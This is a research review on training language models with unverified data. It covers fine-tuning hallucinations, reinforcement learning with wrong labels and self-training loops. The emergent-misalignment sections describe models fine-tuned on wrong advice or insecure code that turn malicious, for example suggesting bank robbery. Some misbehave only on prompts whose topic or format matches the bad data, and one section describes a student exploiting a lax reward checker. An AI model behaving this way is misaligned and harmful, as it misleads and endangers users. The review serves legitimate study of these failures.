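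Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with newer models and looked for the cause. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts it could already recall and 8,000 it could not. Its accuracy on other facts it could recall before training rose to 93% in the first one or two passes through the data, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. Training only on facts it could already recall caused no such drop.

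One possible explanation is that fine-tuning teaches the model to always answer. Another is that the model runs out of room and new facts push out old ones. Kaplan and colleagues tested both with made-up facts about realistic names, such as "Bergadena" for a city, and about random codes. Even a million facts about the codes caused almost no forgetting, but forgetting increased with the number of facts about realistic names. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model could start making mistakes about Milan.

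The codes would have done similar damage if habit or lack of room were the main cause. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with old ones that have similar internal representations. Teacher models usually attach invented facts to realistic people, places, drugs or court cases, so these inventions resemble the new facts that did the damage.

Two changes to training reduced the forgetting. The first penalises the student when its predictions move away from those of an earlier copy of itself. This cut the forgetting from 15 points to about 2, but the student still learned nearly all the new facts, so it would presumably learn false ones too. The second updates only the attention layers, which move information between tokens. The student then learned 1% of the new facts and kept 93.1% accuracy on the old ones, so this method is safer when a developer wants a dataset's style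 but doubts its facts.

Both methods also worked on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, an unverified dataset. Ordinary fine-tuning left accuracy on held-out facts 7.4 points below the highest level reached in these runs. Updating only the attention layers left it 0.9 points below, but a judge model preferred the student's responses slightly less often with this method (47.2% of the time, against 50.5%). The experiment did not separate Alpaca's false facts from its true ones.

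A learned habit of guessing may still explain why models hallucinate about things they never knew. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found that a model's answers to unfamiliar questions imitate the responses paired with unfamiliar questions in its training data. If those responses were confident guesses, the model guesses confidently too. This doesn't conflict with Kaplan's result, which concerns facts the model used to get right.

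### Removing what the student does not know

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tried to prevent both problems by editing the training answers. They started with 3,468 human-written conversations and split each answer into separate claims. They then had the base model, Qwen3-4B, answer several questions about each factual claim, and deleted the claims it could not consistently recall. About a fifth of the factual claims failed this test. If too little of an answer remained, they replaced it with a refusal.

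When the student then wrote short biographies, the share of its claims supported by Wikipedia rose from 36.0% to 56.2%. On a second test of less famous subjects, the share rose from 76.6% to 84.2%. Much of the gain came because the student declined to write 252 of the 500 biographies, compared with 4 after ordinary fine-tuning. The number of supported claims fell by about half, and the number of unsupported claims fell by about 78%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a missing answer is compared with a false one.

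They also tested unverified answers directly. In one version, the base model was trained on its own unchecked answers to the factual questions. In another, a second model first compared the base model's claims with Wikipedia and removed the unsupported ones. Without the check, 34.0% of the claims in the trained model's biographies were supported, slightly less than after training on the human-written answers. The check raised this to 37.8%, and to 42.3% when the base model wrote longer drafts for the checker to cut down. A model's own answers can therefore be unsafe to train on even when they stay within what it "knows", because some of that is wrong.

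### Wrong advice and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as wrong advice, can make it behave harmfully on other subjects too. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code.

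Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance, car maintenance, maths and science, and then write one correct, one obviously wrong and one subtly wrong answer to each question. The obviously wrong answers could be absurd, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong ones sounded plausible and had more technical detail.

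The researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set and tested them with 44 unrelated prompts. They counted a response as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of wrong advice produced misaligned models, and the correct sets did not. One model, trained only on bad car maintenance advice, suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. The scoring may partly explain this difference, because models trained on the obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which the graders classed as incoherent instead of misaligned.

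Wang and colleagues explain the effect by the many kinds of characters a model learns to imitate in its original training, including reckless and malicious ones. Imitating such a character makes bad advice more probable, so fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the character along with the rest of its behaviour. They found an internal feature that was active on text by morally dubious speakers and grew stronger in all the misaligned models. Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

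Some researchers dispute this explanation. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause of the misalignment as still open. Some researchers attribute it to the intent that the data implies, and others to the training process. The paper also notes that the kind of harm varies with the data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control or violate privacy, while models trained on wrong advice tend to recommend harmful things.

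### How much wrong advice it takes

Real datasets mix good and bad answers, so Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of 6,000 examples. When the bad examples were subtly wrong health advice, 25% was enough to cause misalignment. With insecure code it took 75%, and the effect was still mild. The internal feature was already stronger at 5% bad examples, when the behavioural tests detected no misalignment.

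*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) studied the same question with GPT-4o and data that was 10% to 90% correct. The paper contradicts itself about 10–25% wrong data, the range that matters most to developers. Its abstract reports that this amount dramatically degrades performance in the subject, while its results section calls the effect insignificant. The detailed results in the table help to settle this. They give the number of answers, out of 100 test questions, that a judge model rated poor or dangerous after training with obviously wrong examples.

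| Wrong training answers | Code | Finance | Health | Law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not fine-tuned | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 |
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 |

The results section is right on this measure, since up to a quarter of the training answers could be wrong with almost no increase in bad answers from the trained model.

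The top rating gives the abstract's claim more support. The judge rated 89 of the original model's finance answers "excellent", and only 16 after training on data that was 90% correct. In law the number fell from 78 to 9. But the paper's "100% correct" point is GPT-4o before any fine-tuning, not a model trained on entirely correct answers, so fine-tuning itself may have caused the drop. For example, the correct training answers may have been plainer or shorter than GPT-4o's usual ones. Raising the share of wrong answers from 10% to 25% changed the number of excellent answers by no more than four in any subject, which suggests that the errors were not the main cause.

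Broad misalignment needed even more bad data in this study. When 90% of the answers in the finance training data were subtly wrong, 38.9% of the model's responses to unrelated questions were harmful. With 75% wrong answers, 5.0% of responses were harmful, and with 50% or fewer, none were. The models trained on code showed no misalignment at any level of bad data. The health results would be the most useful comparison with OpenAI's 25%, but the paper's table for them repeats the finance figures exactly.

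Ouyang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the tolerable amount of wrong data is "shockingly low". Two of the three researchers work for Invisible Technologies, which supplies training data and so benefits if developers pay for cleaner datasets. That is no reason to reject their measurements, but the measurements support a milder conclusion.

Both studies may have missed some misalignment because their test prompts did not resemble the bad training examples. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When asked to write its answer as a piece of Python text, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with only 20% insecure code. The newer GPT-4.1 reached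 31.2%. Some misalignment appeared even when only 5% of the data was insecure code.

The researchers found the same effect with a simpler dataset. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model behaved normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. If bad examples share a topic or format, a model trained on them can learn to behave badly only on prompts with that topic or format. Developers who doubt one source in a dataset should therefore test the model with prompts that resemble that source.

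The same problem limits a promising repair, which is to train the model further on harmless data. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated misalignment in a model trained on insecure code by training it further on about 120 examples of secure code. Dubiński and colleagues used 10,000 ordinary conversations instead and still found misalignment on prompts with coding cues.

### Which examples cause it, and when it does not appear

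Bad examples differ widely in their effect. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) estimated how strongly each of OpenAI's wrong answers pushed a model towards misalignment, then retrained the model without some of them. After training on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, the open model OLMo 3 7B gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth changed this rate little. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%.

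Training on 5% of the bad advice, about 300 examples, gave roughly the same rate as training on all of it, though the rate ranged from about 20% to 60% depending on which 5% the researchers chose. These runs contained no good advice, so they don't show that a dataset with 5% bad advice and 95% good advice would have this effect.

Paulo and colleagues found no convincing explanation for the differences. Influential examples tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but these traits were only moderately linked to influence, and selecting examples by them worked less well than selecting by estimated influence. The ranking also varied between models. For career and education advice, the examples with the most influence on one model could have the least on another, so a developer can't rely on one list of dangerous examples for every student model.

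The format of the data also affects misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote bad medical advice as code without changing its content. For example, a false rule about blood donation became a function that returned the same false answer. They also rewrote insecure code as advice. Changing the format reduced misalignment by about half on average.

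Li and colleagues found that a test prompt was more likely to produce a harmful answer if the original model represented it internally in a similar way to the training examples. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between harm and the prompt's distance from the training examples was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harm always fell as distance grew. When they gave models an evil character through the prompt instead, harm did not decline with distance. They conclude that the fine-tuned model is generalising from its data in an ordinary way and has not taken on an evil character. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that the damage was uneven and partly predictable before training.

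Context within the data can also suppress the effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the broad misalignment largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented nearly identical insecure code as material for a security course, which made it an appropriate response to the request. Dubiński and colleagues later found that GPT-4.1 trained on such data still misbehaved when test prompts mentioned an educational purpose. In the persona study, spreading a fixed number of bad examples over more subjects increased misalignment. This is a concern for general-purpose datasets, where errors may occur in every subject.

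### Deliberate and accidental errors

The errors in an unverified dataset are usually accidental. In the advice experiments, a model wrote the errors on request, and this difference could matter.

Deliberate errors tend to share a pattern. In the examples that Ouyang and colleagues published, models trained on mostly wrong answers told users that a drooping eyelid needed no doctor, that municipal bonds were almost free of risk, and that roof work needed no safety equipment. All three answers play down a danger. A model can learn a simple rule from such data, which is to give careless advice. The errors that audits have found in synthetic data, such as a missing list, a misread number or an outdated law, have no common pattern, so they should be harder to learn as a rule, as with labels.

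Deliberate errors also contradict answers the student could already give. GPT-4o wrote the wrong advice on purpose and was then fine-tuned on it. Before fine-tuning, it gave acceptable answers to nearly all of the health, law and finance questions in Ouyang's tests. When an error is accidental, the teacher usually didn't recognise it, and a weaker student may have no better answer of its own.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) provides some evidence that this matters. The researchers prepared 20 training sets of factual claims, covering four subjects at five levels of wrongness, and ran them through the original Qwen2.5-7B before any fine-tuning. The more wrong the claims were, the more strongly the model's internal activity pointed towards dishonesty and overconfidence, so it already distinguished badly wrong claims from nearly right ones. The dishonesty measure is less useful for comparing subjects.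 Across all 20 sets, it had almost no correlation (0.05) with the misalignment that appeared after training, though a similar measure of manipulativeness had a strong one (0.78).

Wang and colleagues found that subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. Subtle errors should be harder to recognise, so this suggests that a student doesn't have to recognise an error for it to cause misalignment. The result doesn't settle the matter, though, because GPT-4o had written the subtle errors itself and may well have recognised them too.

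A student model is trained only on the teacher model's text, so a wrong drug dose is the same training example whether the teacher produced it deliberately or by miscalculation. Accidental errors can also be biased in one direction, for example if the teacher's answers tend to reassure patients or rely on a source that understates a risk. In that case, the experiments with deliberate errors are a reasonable guide. For scattered mistakes at the rates that audits usually find, they probably overstate the danger of broad misalignment, but not the danger of the wrong answers themselves.

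Wang and colleagues found that training on deliberately wrong maths answers also caused misalignment. The experiments on accidentally wrong maths solutions measured only accuracy. Giving the models trained on those solutions the same 44 prompts would be a fairly simple and direct way to test whether accidental maths errors cause misalignment too.

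## Reinforcement learning with wrong reference answers

In reinforcement learning, a wrong label does most harm when it matches a mistake the student already tends to make. If the student never gives that answer, it usually learns nothing from the question. Experiments in 2025 seemed to show that wrong labels work almost as well as right ones. A reply in March 2026 found that many of the labels counted as wrong were in fact right, and that training only on truly wrong ones lowered maths test scores by 8.5 to 10 points. Researchers still disagree about how much label noise a student can tolerate and whether a better training method can compensate for the noise.

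### How a wrong label becomes an update

The usual algorithm for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Each rollout gets a reward r of 1 if its final answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO then compares it with the whole group of rollouts for the same question:

advantage of rollout i = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

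Training makes the tokens of a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

In the bakery problem, the right answer is 209 and the teacher's label is 199. Suppose 2 of 8 rollouts end in 199, 5 in 209 and 1 in 211. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The 2 rollouts that repeat the teacher's mistake get (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or +1.73. The other 6, including the 5 that are right, all get the same penalty, (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or −0.58.

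| Rollouts that match the wrong label | Advantage of each match | Advantage of each other rollout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 8 | None | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | None |

When the reference answer is wrong, the penalty for a correct rollout grows with the number of rollouts that match the reference. If a student repeats the teacher's mistake in seven of eight rollouts, training pushes it strongly away from the one correct rollout. If no rollouts match, or all of them do, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from the question.

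*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes active noisy labels, wrong answers that the student sometimes produces and training therefore reinforces, from inactive ones, which the student never produces and which only waste rollouts. In practice the boundary depends on the group size, the number of attempts sampled per question. If a student gives the wrong answer in 5% of its attempts, a group of eight will include it about a third of the time (1 − 0.95⁸ = 34%).

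Training often reinforces a teacher model's wrong answers, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. In the SPARQ problem about polynomials, a smaller model's answer matched the wrong label in 9 of 16 attempts. GRPO would give each of those nine attempts an advantage of +0.88 and each of the other seven, including any correct ones, an advantage of −1.13.

Developers often keep only the questions on which some rollouts match the label and others don't, because the rest give no training signal. This filter removes inactive noisy labels, which are wrong labels that no rollout matches, but keeps active ones, which some rollouts do match.

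### The claim that wrong rewards work

In *Spurious Rewards* (June 2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from Alibaba, with five kinds of reward. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Reward | Which rollouts earned it | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct labels | Those that matched the known answer | 29.1 |
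| Majority vote | Those that matched the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Wrong labels | Those that matched its most common answer, using only questions where that answer was wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Half of them, by chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Those that put an answer in a box | 13.8 |

Training on wrong labels came within 5 points of training on correct ones, but this result depended on the model and the test. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little from wrong or random rewards, and some got worse. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than Qwen's training data, the weak and spurious rewards changed Qwen's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct labels were clearly better.

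The gain from random rewards is the hardest to explain, because their average advantage is zero and the updates should cancel out. Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can change a token's probability. Clipping favours tokens the model is already likely to produce, because the limit is proportional to the token's current probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, while one with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%.

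Before training, 65% of Qwen's answers included Python code in the reasoning, although the model could not run it. Of the answers with code, 61% were right, compared with 28% of those without it. After training with spurious rewards, more than 90% of its answers contained code. Without clipping, random rewards no longer produced reliable gains.

Other researchers suspect that the model had already seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) compared correct rewards with random rewards, inverted rewards and rewards based on the model's own wrong majority answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that paper's main findings. Given 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama 3.1 8B could do so for 3.8%. On a new test that neither model could have seen, only correct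 rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that spurious rewards bring out memorised answers, and traces the effect to particular layers of the model.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports evidence against both explanations. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, it found that the clipping effect was too small to provide a signal and that models outside the Qwen family also improved. The survey treats the cause as unsettled. The dispute matters to developers mainly because a higher score on an old test doesn't show that the labels were correct. The revised abstract of *Spurious Rewards*, from February 2026, contains a similar warning about large gains on Qwen models.

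### How many of the wrong labels were wrong

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined the supposedly wrong labels that Shao and colleagues had used. They read a random sample of 20 and found that 8 were right. Some of the 8 had been counted as wrong because the answer key listed only one of several right answers, and others because the checking program failed to recognise a right answer in a different form.

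One example question in their grading instructions is whether any fraction equal to 7/13 has a denominator 24 larger than its numerator. The reference answer is 28/52, so a program that compares answers would reject the correct response "Yes".

Zhu and Kang then removed the right labels from the whole set in four steps:

1. GPT-5 Pro received each question with its original answer and listed every correct answer it could find.
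2. A program called Math-Verify compared the supposedly wrong label with this list.
3. GPT-5 judged the labels that the program had not matched, looking for answers that were the same in substance.
4. The researchers read 100 random cases, added the judge's mistakes to its instructions and ran it again, then checked a new sample. They did this twice. The last 100 cases had no errors, which puts the judge's error rate below about 3% at 95% confidence.

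This removed 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769 questions. The process can tolerate some mistakes by GPT-5 Pro. If the model lists a false answer and a wrong label happens to match it, the dataset loses a question but gains no correct label.

Zhu and Kang trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned wrong labels and another on correct ones. The copy trained on wrong labels scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another US competition. The MATH-500 gap is firmer evidence than the AIME gap because it amounts to about 45 problems, compared with about 6 of 60 on AIME. Rewarding any boxed answer worked as well as using the wrong labels, or slightly better.

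The average drop in test scores grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were. Zhu and Kang conclude that no level of noise is safe, though a drop of 1.5 points may be acceptable if cleaning the data is expensive.

Part of the 2025 claim still holds. The student trained only on wrong labels did better on its first attempt than the untrained model, as it would have with a reward for format. But it no longer came close to the student trained on correct labels, and when each model had several attempts at a problem, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model, by up to 6.1 points. Zhu and Kang call the earlier findings invalid because correct labels had contaminated the data. That objection can't apply to the random-reward results, which didn't use labels.

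Zhu and Kang also tried labelling each question with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000. Most of these labels should be inactive, yet the student ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model. Rare matches may be the reason. They used groups of 16, where a single rollout that matches the label gets an advantage of +3.87, even though the label is unrelated to the question. By contrast, the random rewards in the 2025 experiment came from a new coin toss for every rollout, so they didn't consistently favour any one answer.

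The training reward was on average 149% higher with wrong labels than with correct ones, because the wrong labels were answers that the model already tended to give. A developer who compared the runs only by reward would therefore have preferred the worse one.

### Human errors in database queries

Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of mistakes made by people, using BIRD, a collection of questions about databases. Each question comes with a human-written reference query in SQL, the standard database language. During training, a program runs the student's query and the reference query and gives a reward if the results match. But if the reference query is wrong, the student usually gets no reward for a correct query.

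The researchers drew 600 training examples at random and corrected 372 of them, or 62%. One researcher proposed corrections and a second checked them, and they repeated this until the example passed. A third settled disagreements, which happened only twice.

They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, separately on the original and the corrected examples. They tested the models on a version of BIRD's test set in which Arcwise had corrected 161 of 498 examples. Training on the original examples gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than training on the corrected ones. The corrected file's name suggests that it held 588 examples instead of 600, but this difference is too small to explain the gap and would favour the uncorrected set.

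This is the best evidence that the problem also occurs with errors that researchers didn't construct. But the dataset was very noisy, so it doesn't show what would happen if only 5% or 10% of the queries were wrong.

### Correcting labels during training

Zhu and Kang tested five modified versions of GRPO on maths data with half the labels wrong. Some change the clipping rule, and some skip groups in which all the rewards are equal. One, PGFC, adjusts the rewards using the exact noise rate, which the researchers supplied. None beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on every test, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct labels. On the BIRD data, models trained with PGFC scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below those trained on corrected queries.

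Yang and colleagues got better results in April 2026 by changing the labels. They had noticed that early in training, a student improves about as quickly on mislabelled questions as on correctly labelled ones. In the bakery problem, the wrong label, 199, pushes the student towards a mistake, but practice on correctly labelled questions improves its multiplication in general, so the correct answer, 209, can still become more common. Later in training, the student starts to fall behind on the mislabelled questions.

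Their method, online label refinement, uses that early improvement:

1. For the first few passes through the data, keep every label. After each pass, record the student's most common answer to each question and the share of rollouts that gave it.
2. Fit a straight line to those shares and check that it rises steeply enough. A minimum of 0.05 per pass usually worked best.
3. Check that the current most common answer has also been the most common one over the earlier passes.
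4. If the answer passes both checks, use it as the label. Otherwise keep the original.

Suppose 209 is the most common answer to the bakery problem on each of five passes, appearing in 3, 4, 4, 5 and then 6 of the 8 rollouts. Its share rises by about 0.09 per pass, so 209 replaces 199 as the label.

The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small general model, on 800 maths problems. For inactive noise, the researchers replaced labels with text the model was unlikely to write. For active noise, they used wrong answers from the model's current rollouts. The table gives the average score on six maths tests. The model scored 24.8 before this training.

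| Wrong labels | Inactive | Inactive, with refinement | Active | Active, with refinement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

With refinement, a student trained with 50% inactive noise did as well as one with 10% wrong labels. The benefit was smaller when 70% or 90% of the labels were wrong, and with 90% active noise the refined student scored about the same as the untrained model. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. For example, refinement worked better with 50% active noise than with 30%, which is otherwise hard to explain.

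Raising the share of inactive labels from 10% to 50% also lowered the score, by 8.4 points without refinement, even though such labels should only shrink the dataset.

When half the labels were wrong, a student trained without the original labels, on the majority vote of its own rollouts, scored 36.9, slightly higher than students trained with ordinary GRPO on either kind of noise. Refinement did better than both because it kept the original labels until the student had a more reliable answer.

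More than 90% of the most common answers that passed both checks were right in the run with 50% active noise, and dropping either check reduced that share by about 20 points. Refinement also raised the score with 4,000 problems, by 3.6 points with active noise and 5.6 with inactive noise. An older method for noisy labels, which treats the examples with the lowest loss as correctly labeled, cut the score from 35.5 to 18.1 with active noise. In GRPO, a low loss often means that all the rollouts got the same reward, so the method selected questions the model could learn little from.

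### Why the two papers disagree about remedies

The methods that Zhu and Kang tested keep the wrong labels and change only how the student learns from them. Knowing the exact noise rate isn't enough to identify the wrong labels. Online label refinement tries to identify them one by one, so its success is consistent with the other methods' failure.

The two studies also used different kinds of wrong labels. In Zhu and Kang's maths data, the wrong labels were the model's own most common answers to questions it usually got wrong. Refinement would probably fail on these questions, because the majority vote would confirm the wrong label. Yang and colleagues mostly had an easier case, because they replaced correct labels on ordinary problems. In their run with 50% active noise, the student's most common answer was soon right on more than 60% of the questions.

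The theorem behind their method depends on this. It assumes that the right answer is more probable than the wrong label at the start, and that what the student learns from one question helps on others. It also sets a limit on the noise rate:

limit = γG꜀ / (γG꜀ + Gₙ)

G꜀ and Gₙ are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly labelled and mislabelled questions, and γ measures how much learning carries over from the first group to the second. If G꜀ and Gₙ are equal, the noise limit is 50% when γ is 1 and 33% when γ is 0.5. The limit would therefore be lower for a dataset of unrelated questions than for one in which the same skills recur.

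Neither paper tried refinement on Zhu and Kang's cleaned wrong labels, which would be the most direct test. In *DE-Venus*, a training framework released in September, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a stricter version that replaces a label only if the new answer has a better record than the old one by a set margin. This should prevent some bad replacements, but it won't help on questions where the student prefers the wrong answer. They acknowledge that refinement reduces but doesn't eliminate the damage from extreme noise.

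### How much noise a student tolerates

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that models tolerated wrong labels much better than Zhu and Kang had reported, although both studies used the model's own mistakes as wrong labels. For each question they corrupted, they sampled 96 answers and used the most frequent wrong one as the label. With up to 30% of 2,048 labels wrong, most models did nearly as well as with clean data. Qwen models kept improving on maths and science even at 70%. Llama models got worse at 50%, as did Qwen on puzzles about graphs, a subject that is rare in its original training data.

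The choice of questions probably explains part of the difference. Rahman and colleagues used only questions that the model had solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts, so it could already produce the right answer to each one, and often did so more frequently than it gave the wrong label. They also used a program to decide which answers were wrong, the step that let correct labels into the 2025 data. If 16.4% of their supposedly wrong labels were also correct, a nominal noise rate of 70% would really be about 59%, which is still a lot of noise to tolerate.

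In Rahman and colleagues' maths experiments, Llama's training reward was almost the same at every noise level, so it memorised wrong answers about as easily as right ones. They partly fixed this by training a base version of Llama 3.2 3B on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, and then on reasoning traces with correct final answers, before starting reinforcement learning. The model then improved during reinforcement learning even when 70% of its labels were wrong.

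*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026) suggests why scattered mistakes may do little damage. Each update combines many questions. Errors that push the student in unrelated directions largely cancel out, while the updates that teach skills shared across questions add up. The paper's measurements on five models support this explanation, which also fits the finding from fine-tuning that errors do more harm when they agree. The paper predicts trouble when many questions share a misconception, or when training returns to the same questions until their errors accumulate.

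Zhu and Kang's results fit the second prediction. Their student did best after about 200 steps on wrong labels, roughly one pass through the data, and then declined. But *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* trained only one model, in short runs, so this explanation needs more testing.

There is also evidence that training can tolerate random errors in the reward. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, so that wrong answers to those questions earned a reward and right ones didn't. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were reversed. With 40% reversed, right answers earn a reward 60% of the time and wrong ones 40%, so training still favors right answers, though less strongly. With 50% reversed, right and wrong answers are equally likely to earn a reward, and the model didn't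 learn.

Reversing the rewards spreads them over every possible wrong answer, while a wrong label rewards only one. Gupta and Joshi use this difference between random errors and errors that follow the model's own mistakes to reconcile most of the conflicting results. The only remedy they found to have worked for wrong reference answers was checking the labels again, but their survey does not cover online label refinement.

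The worst errors in the survey are those a student can exploit on any question. When Egashira and colleagues made a checker accept every answer containing the word "python", accuracy on simple arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. A dataset could create a milder version of this problem if, for example, a faulty script gave thousands of questions the reference answer 0. The student could then earn rewards by always answering 0.

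Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used the Qwen family. Where researchers also tested Llama, it usually tolerated less noise. In Lv's experiment, for example, Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed. Other models may therefore not withstand the noise levels that Qwen did.

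## Models that write their own questions and answers over several rounds

A model that trains on its own questions and answers can improve for a few rounds, but it tends to get worse if the process continues. In R-Zero, a system of this kind, a small model's average maths score rose by 6.5 points over three rounds. In a later ten-round run, the score ended 11.6 points below its starting point. Wrong labels and invalid questions became more common over the rounds, and the questions became more alike. Invalid questions seem to do more lasting harm than repetitive ones.

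### The R-Zero loop

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, started with two copies of one base model and no training data. One copy, the questioner, writes maths problems, and the other, the solver, answers them. Each round works as follows:

1. The questioner writes problems and the solver answers each one 10 times. If a share s of the answers match the most common one, the questioner earns 1 − 2|s − 0.5|, which is highest when half of them match. It loses some of this reward if the problem's wording resembles others in the same batch.
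2. After five training steps, the questioner writes 8,000 new problems. The solver answers each of these 10 times, and its most common answer becomes the label.
3. A filter keeps the problems on which 3 to 7 of the 10 answers match the label.
4. The solver trains on these problems for 15 steps with GRPO, earning a reward whenever its answer matches the label.
5. The next round starts with the two updated copies.

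No step uses information from outside the model. Every wrong label that passes the filter is an answer the solver gave in 30% to 70% of its attempts, so all of the label noise is active.

Suppose 5 of the solver's 10 attempts at the bakery problem end in 199 and 4 end in the correct 209. The most common answer, 199, becomes the label, and training on it makes that answer more common, so it may win the next vote by 7 to 2. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this feedback and reports that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder. Repeated voting also narrows the range of answers the model produces. According to *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025), this makes other correct solutions harder to recover in later rounds.

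### How the labels change

Huang and colleagues checked the labels of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, by comparing them with GPT-4o's answers on 200 questions per round. In a separate analysis, they had Gemini judge the labels. The model's average maths score was 42.6 before the first round.

| Round | Labels right according to GPT-4o | Labels right according to Gemini | Average maths score |
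| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 79% | 71.0% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69% | 56.2% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63% | 48.8% | 49.1 |
| 4 | Not reported | 42.2% | 46.5 |

The two measurements differ by 8 to 14 points, and no person checked either, so the downward trend is more reliable than any single figure. Harder questions explain part of the trend. The round-one solver agreed with GPT-4o on 59% of round-one questions but only 47% of round-three questions.

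The score kept rising until about half the labels were wrong, then fell. Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the only cause of the decline. They ran the loop with models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and in each round label accuracy was almost the same for all three. The smallest model began to decline after round one, when 71% of its labels were right, while the largest improved until round three. Wrong labels could still be the main cause, because smaller models may tolerate fewer of them.

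Using separate copies of the model to write and answer the questions helped. When one model did both, its label accuracy fell from 63.4% to 32.6% by round three, and its score declined after the first round. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote.

### Questions with no right answer

Falling label accuracy can hide the fact that some questions have no right answer. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), including R-Zero's lead author, reran the loop in *Questioning the Questions* and sampled 200 new questions from each round. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol judged 76.5% of them valid in round one and 39.5% in round five. Only 27.6% of the round-five questions that passed the agreement filter were valid.

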